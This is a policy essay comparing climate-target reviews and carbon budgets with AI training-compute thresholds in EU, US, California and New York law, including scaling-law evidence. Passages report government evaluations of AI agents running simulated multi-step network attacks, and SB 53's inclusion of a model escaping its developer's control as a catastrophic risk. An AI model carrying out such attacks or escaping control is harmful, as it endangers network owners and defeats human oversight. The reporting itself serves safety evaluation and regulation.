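When governments adopted the 2 °C goal at the United Nations climate conference in Cancún in 2010, they also agreed to review whether it was adequate, starting in 2013 and finishing by 2015. The mandate required the review to consider strengthening the goal, possibly to 1.5 °C, but did not mention weakening it. In 2011 governments added that further reviews should follow each major IPCC report or take place at least every seven years. The secretariat of the UN climate convention (UNFCCC) compiled these texts in *Relevant decisions of the COP and conclusions adopted by the subsidiary bodies* (2020).

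The core of the first review was a "structured expert dialogue", in which government delegates put about 260 questions to more than 70 experts between June 2013 and February 2015. The two officials who ran it summarised the results in UNFCCC's *Report on the structured expert dialogue on the 2013–2015 review* (2015). They rejected the idea of 2 °C as a "guardrail" below which warming was safe, because many poor people and vulnerable ecosystems would face very high risks before warming reached that level. They preferred to call it a "defence line" that should be pushed as low as possible. They acknowledged that the science on 1.5 °C was less robust, and that nobody knew whether risk rose smoothly between 1.5 °C and 2 °C or jumped at some point. They still suggested that governments might aim as far below 2 °C as they could, as a precaution.

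In December 2015 governments closed the review by restating the goal as "well below 2 °C", with efforts to limit warming to 1.5 °C. UNFCCC's *Periodic Review* calls the review a "contributing factor" in that change, which seems about right. Small island states and the poorest countries had been asking for 1.5 °C since December 2008, and the Cancún decision mentioned the figure before any expert had testified. The review gave this existing demand a deadline and a body of evidence. It is hard to know whether the demand would have succeeded without them.

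The second review also ran on time, from late 2020 to 2022, but governments had agreed in 2019 that its outcome would not alter or redefine the goal. They asked it only to improve their understanding of the goal and to assess progress. There is a case for that restriction, since the Paris wording was a recent and delicate compromise, and reopening it might have weakened it. Still, the restriction made the review closer to a discussion, because it could not change the number. In 2024 governments considered whether to hold further reviews and put off the decision for another year, according to UNFCCC's *Periodic review of the long-term global goal under the Convention*.

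### From concentrations to carbon budgets

While governments were arguing over temperatures, scientists replaced the concentration ceiling with another proxy for warming, a carbon budget, which caps the total carbon dioxide emitted over a long period. A concentration ceiling does not specify how much carbon dioxide the world may emit, because oceans and forests absorb part of it. It is also unclear whether temporarily exceeding the ceiling breaks the rule. A carbon budget works because warming rises almost in a straight line with the total carbon dioxide people have ever emitted, largely regardless of when they emitted it.

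The best-known early budget comes from Meinshausen, Meinshausen and colleagues (2009), in *Greenhouse-gas emission targets for limiting global warming to 2 °C*. They took about 1,000 possible paths for future emissions and ran each through the simple climate model MAGICC hundreds of times, varying 82 settings within limits that past observations allow. The share of runs that passed 2 °C gave the risk for that path. Plotted against total emissions, the risks fell close to a single curve:

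| Carbon dioxide emitted, 2000–2049 | Risk of passing 2 °C | Range across published sensitivity curves |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 Gt | 25% | 10–42% |
| 1,440 Gt | 50% | 29–70% |

The world had already emitted 234 gigatonnes (Gt), or 234 billion tonnes, between 2000 and 2006. If emissions stayed at 36.3 Gt a year, the smaller budget would run out in 2027 and the larger one in 2039. Burning all the coal, oil and gas that companies could profitably extract would release about 2,800 Gt.

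The budget improved on 550 ppm by stating the accepted risk alongside the number, so anyone choosing 1,440 Gt could see that they were accepting an even chance of exceeding the temperature limit. The wide ranges show that the budget did little to settle how sensitive the climate is. The budget also changed the form a national target could take. If total emissions are fixed, annual emissions must eventually reach net zero, whatever the temperature limit, and an 80 per cent cut only delays the date the budget runs out. Britain adopted a net zero target ten years after these figures appeared.

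In *Twenty-six Questions and Answers in regard to the study* (Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, 2009), Malte Meinshausen and Bill Hare warned that governments would be tempted to delay if they had only a budget with a distant end date. They thought governments also needed milestones well before 2050.

The IPCC kept using concentrations in its reports, and its figures rose as well as fell. The commentary *1.5°C or 2°C* reproduces a table from the IPCC's 2014 assessment, in which warming is "likely" to stay below 2 °C this century if greenhouse gases stand at 430 to 480 ppm of CO2-equivalent in 2100. That range is higher than the 2007 figure of about 410 ppm, partly because the older figure concerned eventual warming. At around 550 ppm, the IPCC still thought warming was more likely than not to exceed 2 °C.

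### What delay costs

Under a fixed emissions budget, the longer the world waits to cut emissions, the faster it must cut them. If the world emits E tonnes this year and cuts emissions by a fraction r every year after that, it will emit E/r tonnes in all. The required rate of cuts is therefore this year's emissions divided by the remaining budget. Each year of delay shrinks that budget, so the required rate rises by more each year. The next table applies this to the 2009 figures. It assumes that emissions stay at 36.3 Gt a year until the cuts begin and that the budget covers all later emissions.

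| Cuts begin in | Yearly cut for 1,000 Gt | Yearly cut for 1,440 Gt |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 5.5% | 3.3% |
| 2020 | 12.3% | 4.9% |
| 2030 | budget already spent | 9.8% |

Ten years of delay multiplies the required rate of emissions cuts by between 1.5 and 2.2, and twenty years at least triples it. More detailed estimates are of the same order. Modern Power Systems' *UK warns of dangerous climate change*, a trade magazine's summary of the book from the Exeter conference, gives a factor of three to seven for a 20-year delay and says even five years could matter. Experts told the UN dialogue that waiting until 2030 would double the yearly cuts needed afterwards, from about 3 to 6 per cent. Meinshausen and Hare assumed that emissions would keep growing until they peaked, which makes the required cuts steeper. Moving the peak from 2015 to 2025 raised the yearly cut from 3.6 per cent of 1990 emissions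 to more than 10 per cent. Looking back on the 2010s, the climate policy researcher Niklas Höhne told The London Economic that the world had believed in 2010 that it had 30 years to halve emissions, and now had ten.

These figures measure the cost of cutting emissions late, and only part of that cost comes from revising a target late. Britain's slow revision probably cost little. The Act's first five-year limit on emissions began in 2008, so no legal limit ever followed the 60 per cent path. The cost is larger where people build things to suit the old target, because a power station approved under a loose target may run for 40 years.

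### Were the tighter numbers feasible?

Many people doubted that the target could be met. IPPR asked whether an 80 per cent cut was "even remotely possible" and whether Britons would have to stop flying. Oil Change International's *UK 80% CO2 cut needed by 2050* reports that Lord Turner answered that the target was "challenging but feasible" at a cost of 1 to 2 per cent of national income in 2050. The Committee had checked affordability as well as the science before recommending the target.

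In 2009, the scientists Martin Parry, Jason Lowe and Clair Hanson raised a broader doubt. They wrote that the world would probably overshoot its climate targets and should put more effort into adapting. Meinshausen and Hare replied that the three had used one of the most pessimistic published curves for climate sensitivity. They also worried that such statements could be self-fulfilling if governments took them as scientific permission to give up.

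Those who doubted that 1.5 °C was achievable now look right, but that doesn't justify a 550 ppm target. A government that considers 450 ppm out of reach can say so and accept more than 2 °C of warming. Keeping 550 ppm while still promising 2 °C hides that choice. Feasibility also depends on when people act. On the simple arithmetic above, the 1,000 Gt budget was demanding in 2010 and impossible by 2030.

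When the IPCC slightly lowered its assessment of climate sensitivity, some people argued that this allowed more time to cut emissions. Carbon Brief's *No time for delay in cutting greenhouse gas emissions, say IPCC scientists* describes a reply by Thomas Stocker and Myles Allen, who concluded that it did not. A small reduction in sensitivity enlarges the carbon budget a little, but continuing emissions soon use up the difference.

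### Did lower targets change emissions?

In 1996 the EU committed to limiting warming to 2 °C, but there is little sign that the target slowed global emissions in its first decade or so. Participants in the UN dialogue heard that emissions grew more between 2000 and 2010 than in any of the previous three decades. The World Meteorological Organization put carbon dioxide at about 424 ppm in 2024, up from 379 ppm in 2005. At the average pace of those years, it would pass 441 ppm in the early 2030s and 550 ppm in the late 2070s. If climate sensitivity is 3 °C, 441 ppm is enough for 2 °C of warming.

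The outlook for warming has improved more than the concentration has. UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft for the November 2026 climate conference in Antalya, reports that some projections before the Paris Agreement exceeded 4 °C, compared with about 2.6 °C now if countries fully carry out their current plans. It also projects that warming will peak above 1.5 °C. Governments never adopted the draft, which was meant to become a "pact" (Carbon Brief, *COP31*, 2026). Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU's insistence on a reference to moving away from fossil fuels. The fall from 4 to 2.6 °C is weak evidence that targets work, because the lower figure assumes that countries keep their promises and because cheaper wind and solar power account for some of the fall.

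Britain offers a better test, though even there the answer is uncertain. Its emissions had fallen to about half their 1990 level by 2024, but part of that fall came from replacing coal with gas in the 1990s, before anyone had set a target for 2050. We also can't know what emissions would have been if Britain had kept the 60 per cent target. The revision clearly changed the advice on targets for earlier dates, because the Committee worked backwards from 2050 to set them. In 2010, two years after the 2050 target rose to 80 per cent, the Committee recommended a 60 per cent cut by 2030. This was the same percentage the Royal Commission had recommended, but twenty years sooner and covering more gases.

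## How well is it known how AI risk grows with training compute?

Scientists could show that 550 ppm was too high because they had a formula for calculating warming from concentration, and only one number in it was poorly known. To check the European threshold of 10^25 operations in a similar way, they would need to calculate harm from training operations. AI researchers have a formula relating operations to a model's prediction error. To relate prediction error to harm, they have only test results, and they disagree about how well those results predict what larger models will do.

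### Two chains

Carbon dioxide emissions raise the concentration of the gas in the atmosphere, which traps more heat, and the resulting warming of the Earth's surface does damage. With AI, more training compute lowers a model's prediction error, a model with lower error can do more, and some of the ways people use those abilities cause harm.

| Link | What people can measure | How tightly it holds |
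|---|---|---|
| Emissions to concentration | Fuel burned, gas in the air | Closely, though oceans and forests absorb a varying share |
| Concentration to heating | How each gas absorbs heat | Closely for carbon dioxide, loosely for aerosols |
| Heating to warming | Air temperature, ocean heat, past climates | Likely between 2.5 and 4 °C per doubling |
| Warming to damage | Sea level, ice loss, harvests | Loosely, and what counts as too much is a judgment |
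| Compute to error | Operations, error on unseen text | Closely, for one training method and one set of data |
| Error to ability | Scores on tests | Closely for some tasks, hardly at all for others |
| Ability to use | Numbers of users, detected misuse | Loosely |
| Use to harm | Incidents, simulated attacks | Loosely, and it depends on defences |

The first three climate links are physics, and most of their uncertainty comes from the third, climate sensitivity, where the top of the likely range is only 1.6 times the bottom. In AI, the difficulty begins at the second link, where researchers often don't know the shape of the curve.

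### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. A scaling law is a curve fitted to the losses of models of different sizes. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used form, which in simpler letters is:

loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and D is the amount of training data. E is the error that remains however large N and D become. Researchers find E, A, B, a and b by fitting the curve to real training runs. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so a developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a bigger model and more data.

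With the best choice, the avoidable part of the loss (everything above E) is proportional to compute raised to the power −ab/(a+b). If a and b are both 0.3, that power is −0.15, and ten times the compute removes about 29 per cent of the avoidable loss. The next tenfold increase removes 29 per cent of what is left, so the effect depends on the ratio of the increase, as it does in the warming formula.

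Unlike the warming formula, the AI scaling law has no agreed theory behind it and is hard to fit. The two most influential studies contradicted each other. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues concluded that model size should grow much faster than data as compute increases, and developers trained several large models on too little data as a result. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at the same rate. The fit also depends heavily on tuning, the search for good training settings. When Lourie and colleagues tried 4 or 16 settings for each model size, they couldn't see a law. With 256 they found an accurate one, even for models of a few million parameters, although small errors still compounded when they extrapolated to larger models.

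### From error to dangerous ability

A regulator cares about what a model can do, but the relationship between ability and loss varies by task. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 ordinary tests from an earlier study, including reading comprehension and common-sense questions. Scores on 18 of them, or 39 per cent, rose smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the other 28, scores jumped suddenly, fluctuated, showed no trend or got worse. Changing the text used to measure loss could also reverse which of two training datasets looked better. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still describes reliable prediction of task performance as a challenge.

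More encouragingly, two models trained on the same data to the same loss have about the same abilities, even if they differ in size or design. The 2026 work on small models relies on this result. It helps a developer compare its own models, but it doesn't help a regulator much, because rival companies use different data and the result doesn't show at what loss a new ability will appear.

Part of the difficulty is that loss is an average over a large body of text, and a dangerous ability may involve very little of it. Dangerous tasks also tend to have many steps. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, a paper from the British government's AI Security Institute, includes a test in which models attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. A model that succeeds at each step 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, would complete the whole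 attack 3 per cent of the time. With a 99 per cent success rate at each step, it would complete the attack 72 per cent of the time. Real attackers can retry a failed step, which weakens this effect, but steady improvement at each step can still look like a sudden jump in the final result.

### From ability to harm

The last two links depend on things that an operation count doesn't measure. One is how a model tends to behave. *CRiskEval* (2024) asked five models of different sizes from the Chinese Qwen1.5 series about risky choices. As the models got larger, their tendency to choose risky answers first fell and then rose. The models are old and the questions were hypothetical, so the result is weak evidence about current systems, but it does show that this tendency need not rise steadily with model size.

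Risk also depends on how well potential victims can defend themselves. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), AI agents attacked simulated networks and succeeded 41 to 100 per cent of the time when nobody was defending. When the researchers added AI defenders, the success rate fell to between 0 and 55 per cent, though the attackers' training compute was the same. Similarly, a sea wall reduces the damage from a given amount of warming, but it takes years to build, whereas a software defence can spread in days if people install it.

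### Is compute good enough for a filter?

Heim and Koessler defend training compute, a crude proxy for risk, only as an initial filter. The operation count is available before training starts, and a company that rents out chips can verify it without seeing the developer's code or data. The count is also hard to cheat, because training with less compute produces a less able model, whereas a developer can adjust a benchmark score without changing much else. Because compute costs money, a high threshold exempts small firms and universities. Heim and Koessler add that cruder measures should carry lighter and more provisional duties.

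Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, thinks compute is too poor a proxy for risk even for current rules. Hooker, who then headed the research lab of the AI developer Cohere, points out that no policy had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 operations rather than another number. Forecasts could not justify the choice, because scaling laws reliably predict only loss. Some abilities are exceptions, such as code generation, which has followed a fairly predictable curve over ten orders of magnitude of compute, but others have been erratic. The US order also set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological data. One such model soon exceeded it sixfold without clearly posing more risk than earlier ones.

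Hooker's best-known evidence is that small models keep overtaking large ones. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed BLOOM, with 176 billion, and the average score of the best small models on a public leaderboard rose from 39 to 77 per cent in two years. This evidence against compute thresholds is weaker than it first appears, because training compute depends on the amount of data as well as the number of parameters. A small model trained on a lot of data can use as many operations as a large one trained on little. Better algorithms also explain much of the improvement over time, which is a reason to update a threshold but not necessarily to abandon it.

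Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges what the thresholds are for. They see them as a filter, which only has to separate models that might be dangerous from the many that almost certainly aren't. The developer's obligations can then depend on tests of the model's abilities. This works well for harmless models above the threshold but less well for dangerous models below it, because the filter exempts them from the tests. Hooker expects more dangerous models to fall below the threshold as small models improve, and would rank models by an index of several measures instead of compute alone.

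The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since neither wants compute to determine what a developer may do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also argues that compute is too imperfect a proxy to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. That imperfection is a bigger problem for compute ceilings, such as MIRI's proposed ban above 10^24 operations, than for the AI Act's trigger. Nobody can show that the risk becomes unacceptable at 10^24, so MIRI's case has to rest on the danger of finding out too late where it does.

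The filter's quality then depends on how many dangerous models it misses. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defended the thresholds by arguing that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute, but that stopped being true in 2025.

### Reinforcement learning

Developers first train a language model to predict text (pre-training), then improve it further (post-training). Much of post-training is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers.

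According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most developers used to spend about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. From about September 2024, new reinforcement learning methods let them match an earlier model's performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, thinks this is how OpenAI's GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks while probably using less training compute.

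By its rough figures, a model that once needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training now needs $20 million and $2 million. At Heim and Koessler's price of $7 million for 10^25 operations, the total falls from about 3 × 10^26 operations to about 3 × 10^25. An equally capable model would therefore drop below the old American threshold but stay above the European one. A compute threshold still works as a filter for such models if it is low enough to leave a wide margin.

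In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute, partly because later training usually took about 1 per cent as much compute and partly because no scaling law covered it. Both reasons have since weakened. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold from o1 to its successor, o3. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, by the industry analysts Kourabi and Patel (2026), credits this kind of training with the major gains of the preceding months.

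Khatri and colleagues also proposed a scaling law for it, after experiments that took more than 400,000 hours of chip time:

R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the share of problems the model solves after reinforcement learning with compute C, and R0 is the share it solved at the start. A is the ceiling R approaches as compute grows. M is the compute at which R is halfway from R0 to A, and B sets how steeply the S-shaped curve rises. For the best method, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours of a run closely predicted the next 50,000.

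However, the ceiling varied with the method. On mathematics problems, doing the arithmetic in the model's last layer at higher precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. The higher precision would hardly change a count of operations. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that such curves extrapolate well to twice the compute in mathematics but vary more in coding and planning, which makes predictions there less reliable. Regulators need predictions that hold well beyond a doubling, since even the gap between the European threshold and the old American one is a factor of ten.

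### Compute spent on answering, and distillation

A model can also do better by using more compute on each answer, which doesn't count as training compute. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) offers a rule of thumb that ten times as much compute per answer is worth about five times as much pre-training. By that rule, a model trained with 10^24 operations and given 10,000 times the usual compute per answer would perform roughly like one trained with 10^27. A threshold that took this into account would have to depend on how people use a model as well as on the model itself.

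Ord's main qualification in 2025, that many techniques stopped helping after a certain point, now looks weaker for hacking. AISI tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on its simulated attacks. Performance rose by a steady amount each time compute per answer was multiplied by the same factor, and AISI saw no plateau. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* also found that models succeeded more often with larger compute budgets, so a regulator who tests with little compute may underestimate a model.

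Training still matters. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* argues, in reply to Ord, that reinforcement learning can add abilities that no amount of extra answering time would produce. Extra answering time also costs money on every use, which limits how many attackers can afford it, at least until prices fall.

Distillation creates a different gap, because a developer can use a large "teacher" model to train a small "student" that approaches the teacher's performance with a fraction of the compute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) suggests that regulators should allow for a saving of up to about tenfold. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025), a think-tank paper whose supporters include Amazon and Microsoft, argues that a student is likely to inherit its teacher's risks even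 when it falls below the threshold.

A compute threshold may catch an ability when it first appears in a teacher model but miss it as it spreads to models distilled from that teacher. In *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, Epoch AI expects frontier abilities to become widely available in less than a year, including in models that run on a personal computer.

Climate policy had a milder version of this accounting problem, which scientists solved by counting in CO2-equivalent. Ord's rule of thumb is an attempt to do the same for AI. But the amount of training compute that an extra hour of answering time replaces depends on the task and changes whenever somebody finds a better method, whereas physics determines how much heat a given amount of methane traps.

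### Is there an AI counterpart to climate sensitivity?

Climate sensitivity is useful because it describes one planet and changes little over the period a policy covers. Research groups with different methods estimate the same quantity, so their results can eventually converge.

The exponent in a scaling law describes how a model's loss falls as training compute grows, but not how its dangerous abilities change. A closer equivalent to climate sensitivity would be the gain in a dangerous ability for each tenfold increase in training compute. Researchers could estimate that gain for a particular ability and a particular family of models. The estimate would no longer hold once developers changed their training methods, and it might never have applied to another company's models.

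Governments can more easily track ability over time, but estimates of how fast it is growing are still changing. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete on their own was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends. The IPCC's likely range for climate sensitivity, by contrast, was the same in 2015 as in 1990. The AISI trend doesn't isolate the effect of compute, because training methods and the software around the models were also improving.

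So AI has no single parameter whose uncertainty research can be expected to narrow over the decades. Meinshausen could read the risk of failure at 550 ppm off published curves, but a regulator can't do the same for 10^25 FLOP. The equivalent for AI would be the probability, as of a given date, that a model just below the threshold has a particular dangerous ability.

AI researchers have one large advantage over climate scientists because they can test a model directly as soon as it exists. For example, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that AI systems are helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that would previously have been beyond them. Such findings don't depend on any theory of how ability grows with compute.

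The case for fixing the temperature limit and treating the concentration as provisional applies even more strongly to AI, because training compute is a less direct proxy for harm than concentration is. But the AI threshold is harder to review. A reviewer in 1997 could have found the error in 550 ppm with simple arithmetic, while a reviewer of the 10^25 threshold would have to test models on both sides of it, including some just below it that the law doesn't otherwise require anyone to examine.

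## Which compute thresholds are in law, and who can change them?

A US executive order, the EU's AI Act, a California law and a New York law have all used a training-compute threshold as a trigger to identify AI models that need official attention. They differ in who may change the threshold and whether anyone must review it by a set date.

| | US Executive Order 14110 | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
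|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold (operations) | 10^26, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Status | Revoked January 2025 | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 |
| Reason for the number | None given | Compute approximates ability, but no reason for this figure | Meant to capture frontier models, with the figure taken over from an earlier bill | Matches California |
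| Main duties | Report training plans, security and test results to the government | Notify, test, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | Publish a report on each model, report incidents; large developers also publish a safety framework | As in California, with faster incident reports |
| Who can change it | Secretary of Commerce | European Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | Legislature | Probably only the legislature |
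| Required review | "Regular", with no date | None for the number itself; the whole Act by August 2029 | Yearly, first due 1 January 2027 | Yearly reports from January 2028, with any recommended changes |
| Test for changing it | None stated | The "state of the art" | Whether the definition applies to models "at the frontier" | No specific test |

### Where the numbers came from

None of these numbers rests on a calculation like Meinshausen's for 550 ppm, though the EU comes closest to giving a reason. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes training compute as one of the "relevant approximations" for what a model can do. The drafters wanted to cover models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The recital calls for an "initial threshold" that regulators would then adjust. Recital 112 adds that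 developers allocate computing resources before training, so they can tell early whether a model will meet the threshold.

This explains why the drafters used compute, but not why they chose 10^25 over 10^24 or 10^26. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) traces the number to the technology of 2023. The drafters probably wanted a round figure that would separate that year's leading models from the rest.

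The American figure of 10^26 appeared in the executive order of October 2023, again without an explanation. In 2024 California's legislature put it into a bill, SB 1047, alongside a training cost of more than $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill, but its successor, SB 53, kept the 10^26 figure. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators, lists SB 1047 and the EU's Act among the new bill's inspirations. Its reasoning is that the most advanced models at any time are generally those that take the most compute to train. New York then adopted the figure when it brought its law into line with California's.

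The three American instruments agree on 10^26, but that is weak evidence that the number is right, because the later drafters worked from earlier drafts. The 550 ppm ceiling probably began in a similar way, as a convenient doubling that negotiators were already using.

The EU's recital counts compute used for pre-training, fine-tuning, generating artificial training data and anything else meant to improve a model before release. The state laws also count training after pre-training. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, but lawmakers' broader count has aged well, because developers who have moved compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning still have to include it.

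### The executive order's temporary number

President Biden's order required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to tell the federal government about their training plans, how they protected the finished model from theft, and the results of safety tests. It also instructed the Secretary of Commerce to define which models the reporting rules covered and to update that definition regularly. The 10^26 threshold applied until the Secretary issued a definition.

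On paper, this was the most flexible of the four arrangements, because one official could have changed the threshold without a vote. It was still 10^26 when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. A president can revoke an executive order as easily as issue one, and Trump didn't need to show that the risk had fallen.

### How a model qualifies under the EU's Act

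According to the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its abilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model above the 10^25 compute threshold has high-impact capabilities, so the Commission doesn't have to prove it.

The European Commission's text of *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will, so notification may be due before training has finished. The developer may include arguments that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The developer bears the burden of proof, and if the Commission finds the arguments too weak, it must reject them and the model remains classified as posing systemic risk. In guidelines issued in 2025,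 the Commission expects developers to base their arguments on what the model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). A developer whose model passes the compute threshold can therefore contest the classification with evidence more closely tied to harm than compute is, and that evidence can decide the outcome.

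The Commission can also designate a model that falls below 10^25, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a panel of independent scientists. An annex to the Act lists the criteria, which include the quality and size of the training data, the number of users, how autonomously the model can work and which tools it can access. Six months after a designation, the developer can ask for a reassessment, but only with new reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the developer has to wait another six months before asking again.

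Designation lets the EU cover small but dangerous models that fall below the compute threshold. The experts who advised California on its own law cited it as a good example of flexibility. But developers below the threshold don't have to notify the Commission or run the tests that would reveal a dangerous ability, so the Commission depends on its scientists, outside researchers or an incident to find these models. It also designates models one at a time, which can work for a few, but if efficient training put dozens of dangerous models below 10^25, the Commission would do better to lower the threshold.

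The Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to take precautions and run tests, including adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave (The Star, *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply*, 2025). An EU code of practice sets out ways to comply. The duties applied from August 2025, but the Commission gained its enforcement powers only on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

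### How the Commission could change 10^25

The Commission can change the compute threshold without proposing a new law. It does this through a delegated act, a legal measure it adopts under a power given by the EU's legislators. Article 51 mentions algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons to act, and also lets the Commission add benchmarks and other indicators. The Commission can raise or lower the threshold, and the article favours neither.

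The European Commission's text of *Article 97* sets out the procedure. The Commission consults experts from each member country, adopts the delegated act, and notifies the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. Either body can block the act by objecting within three months, and either can extend that period by three more. The process could take well under a year. Ordinary legislation can move nearly as fast when governments are in a hurry. The Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act, known as the Digital Omnibus, in November 2025, and they took effect on 27 July 2026.

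Parliament and the Council granted the power for five years from August 2024. It renews automatically unless one of them objects, and either can revoke it at any time.

The European Commission "shall" adopt delegated acts "when necessary" for the thresholds to reflect the state of the art. This is a duty, but it sets no deadline for examining the thresholds, and the Commission itself judges whether a change is necessary. Britain's Royal Commission likewise set no date when it asked for a review of the 550 ppm limit. The EU's version is stronger because the body with the duty also has the power to act on it.

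Outside pressure can make up for the lack of a deadline. The Commission listed a review of the compute threshold among its 2026 priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But Bertuzzi reports that in April it had not committed to the update that experts and governments wanted. The legislators also had a chance to act when they negotiated the Digital Omnibus. The official text, copied in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), contains dozens of amendments, but none to Articles 51 or 52.

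### What the EU's scheduled reviews cover

The Act does have a timetable of reviews, in the European Commission's text of *Article 112*, but it mostly concerns other things:

| Due | What the Commission must review |
|---|---|
| Every year | The list of banned AI practices, and the list of "high-risk" uses such as recruitment and policing |
| 2 August 2028, then every four years | The broad areas those high-risk uses fall under, transparency rules, and supervision |
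| 2 August 2029, then every four years | The Act as a whole |
| 2 August 2031 | Enforcement |

The 2029 evaluation of the whole Act is the first that must cover the compute threshold, though the article requiring it doesn't mention the number. The Commission must also report to Parliament and the Council on its delegated powers by about November 2028. That report could show whether the Commission has used its power to change the 10^25 threshold, but the Commission doesn't have to assess in it whether the number is right.

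MIRI cites a threefold yearly fall in the compute required for a given ability. At that rate, an ability that took 10^25 operations when the Act entered into force in August 2024 would take about 4 × 10^22 five years later, in August 2029. This is less than half a per cent of the threshold.

The European Commission published its first annual review, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, in May 2026. It covered only the two lists. Officials consulted national governments, collected 547 responses from companies, researchers and the public, and sorted 3,791 news-based reports of AI incidents and hazards. They found one likely gap in the bans, for systems that generate sexual images of children or of adults who haven't consented. On most other questions they thought it too early to judge, because the rules had barely begun to apply. The closest the review came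 to the dangers behind the compute threshold was one government's suggestion to ban AI systems meant for developing or spreading malware. Officials thought existing EU law seemed to cover such systems, and marked the suggestion for monitoring.

The review offers some evidence about how a yearly schedule works. The incident reports ran only to 31 May 2025, so the evidence was almost a year old when the review came out. That matters less for a list of banned practices than it would for a compute threshold. But lawmakers quickly addressed the gap the review identified. The Digital Omnibus added a ban on such systems from 2 December 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Negotiators agreed on the Omnibus the month the review appeared, so it's hard to say how much the review contributed.

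### California's yearly review

SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, is mainly a disclosure law. It covers "catastrophic risk", which means the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control.

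Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a basic report when it releases the model, and must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert the authorities within 24 hours. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, including the capability thresholds they use. They must review this framework every year. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million.

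Of the four, only California has to re-examine its compute definition on a fixed schedule. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, as reproduced by Public.Law, the state's Department of Technology must advise by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, on any changes needed to the law's definitions of a frontier model and of the developers it covers. The State of California's public register entry for these reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed none as of August 2026.

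The department's report can only advise the Legislature, which would have to pass a bill to change the number. Earlier proposals would have given officials more power. SB 1047 would have set up a Board of Frontier Models able to update which models the law covered. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that an early draft of SB 53 let the state's Attorney General adjust the definitions by regulation. The sponsors removed that power, along with several other provisions, to meet objections to the bill.

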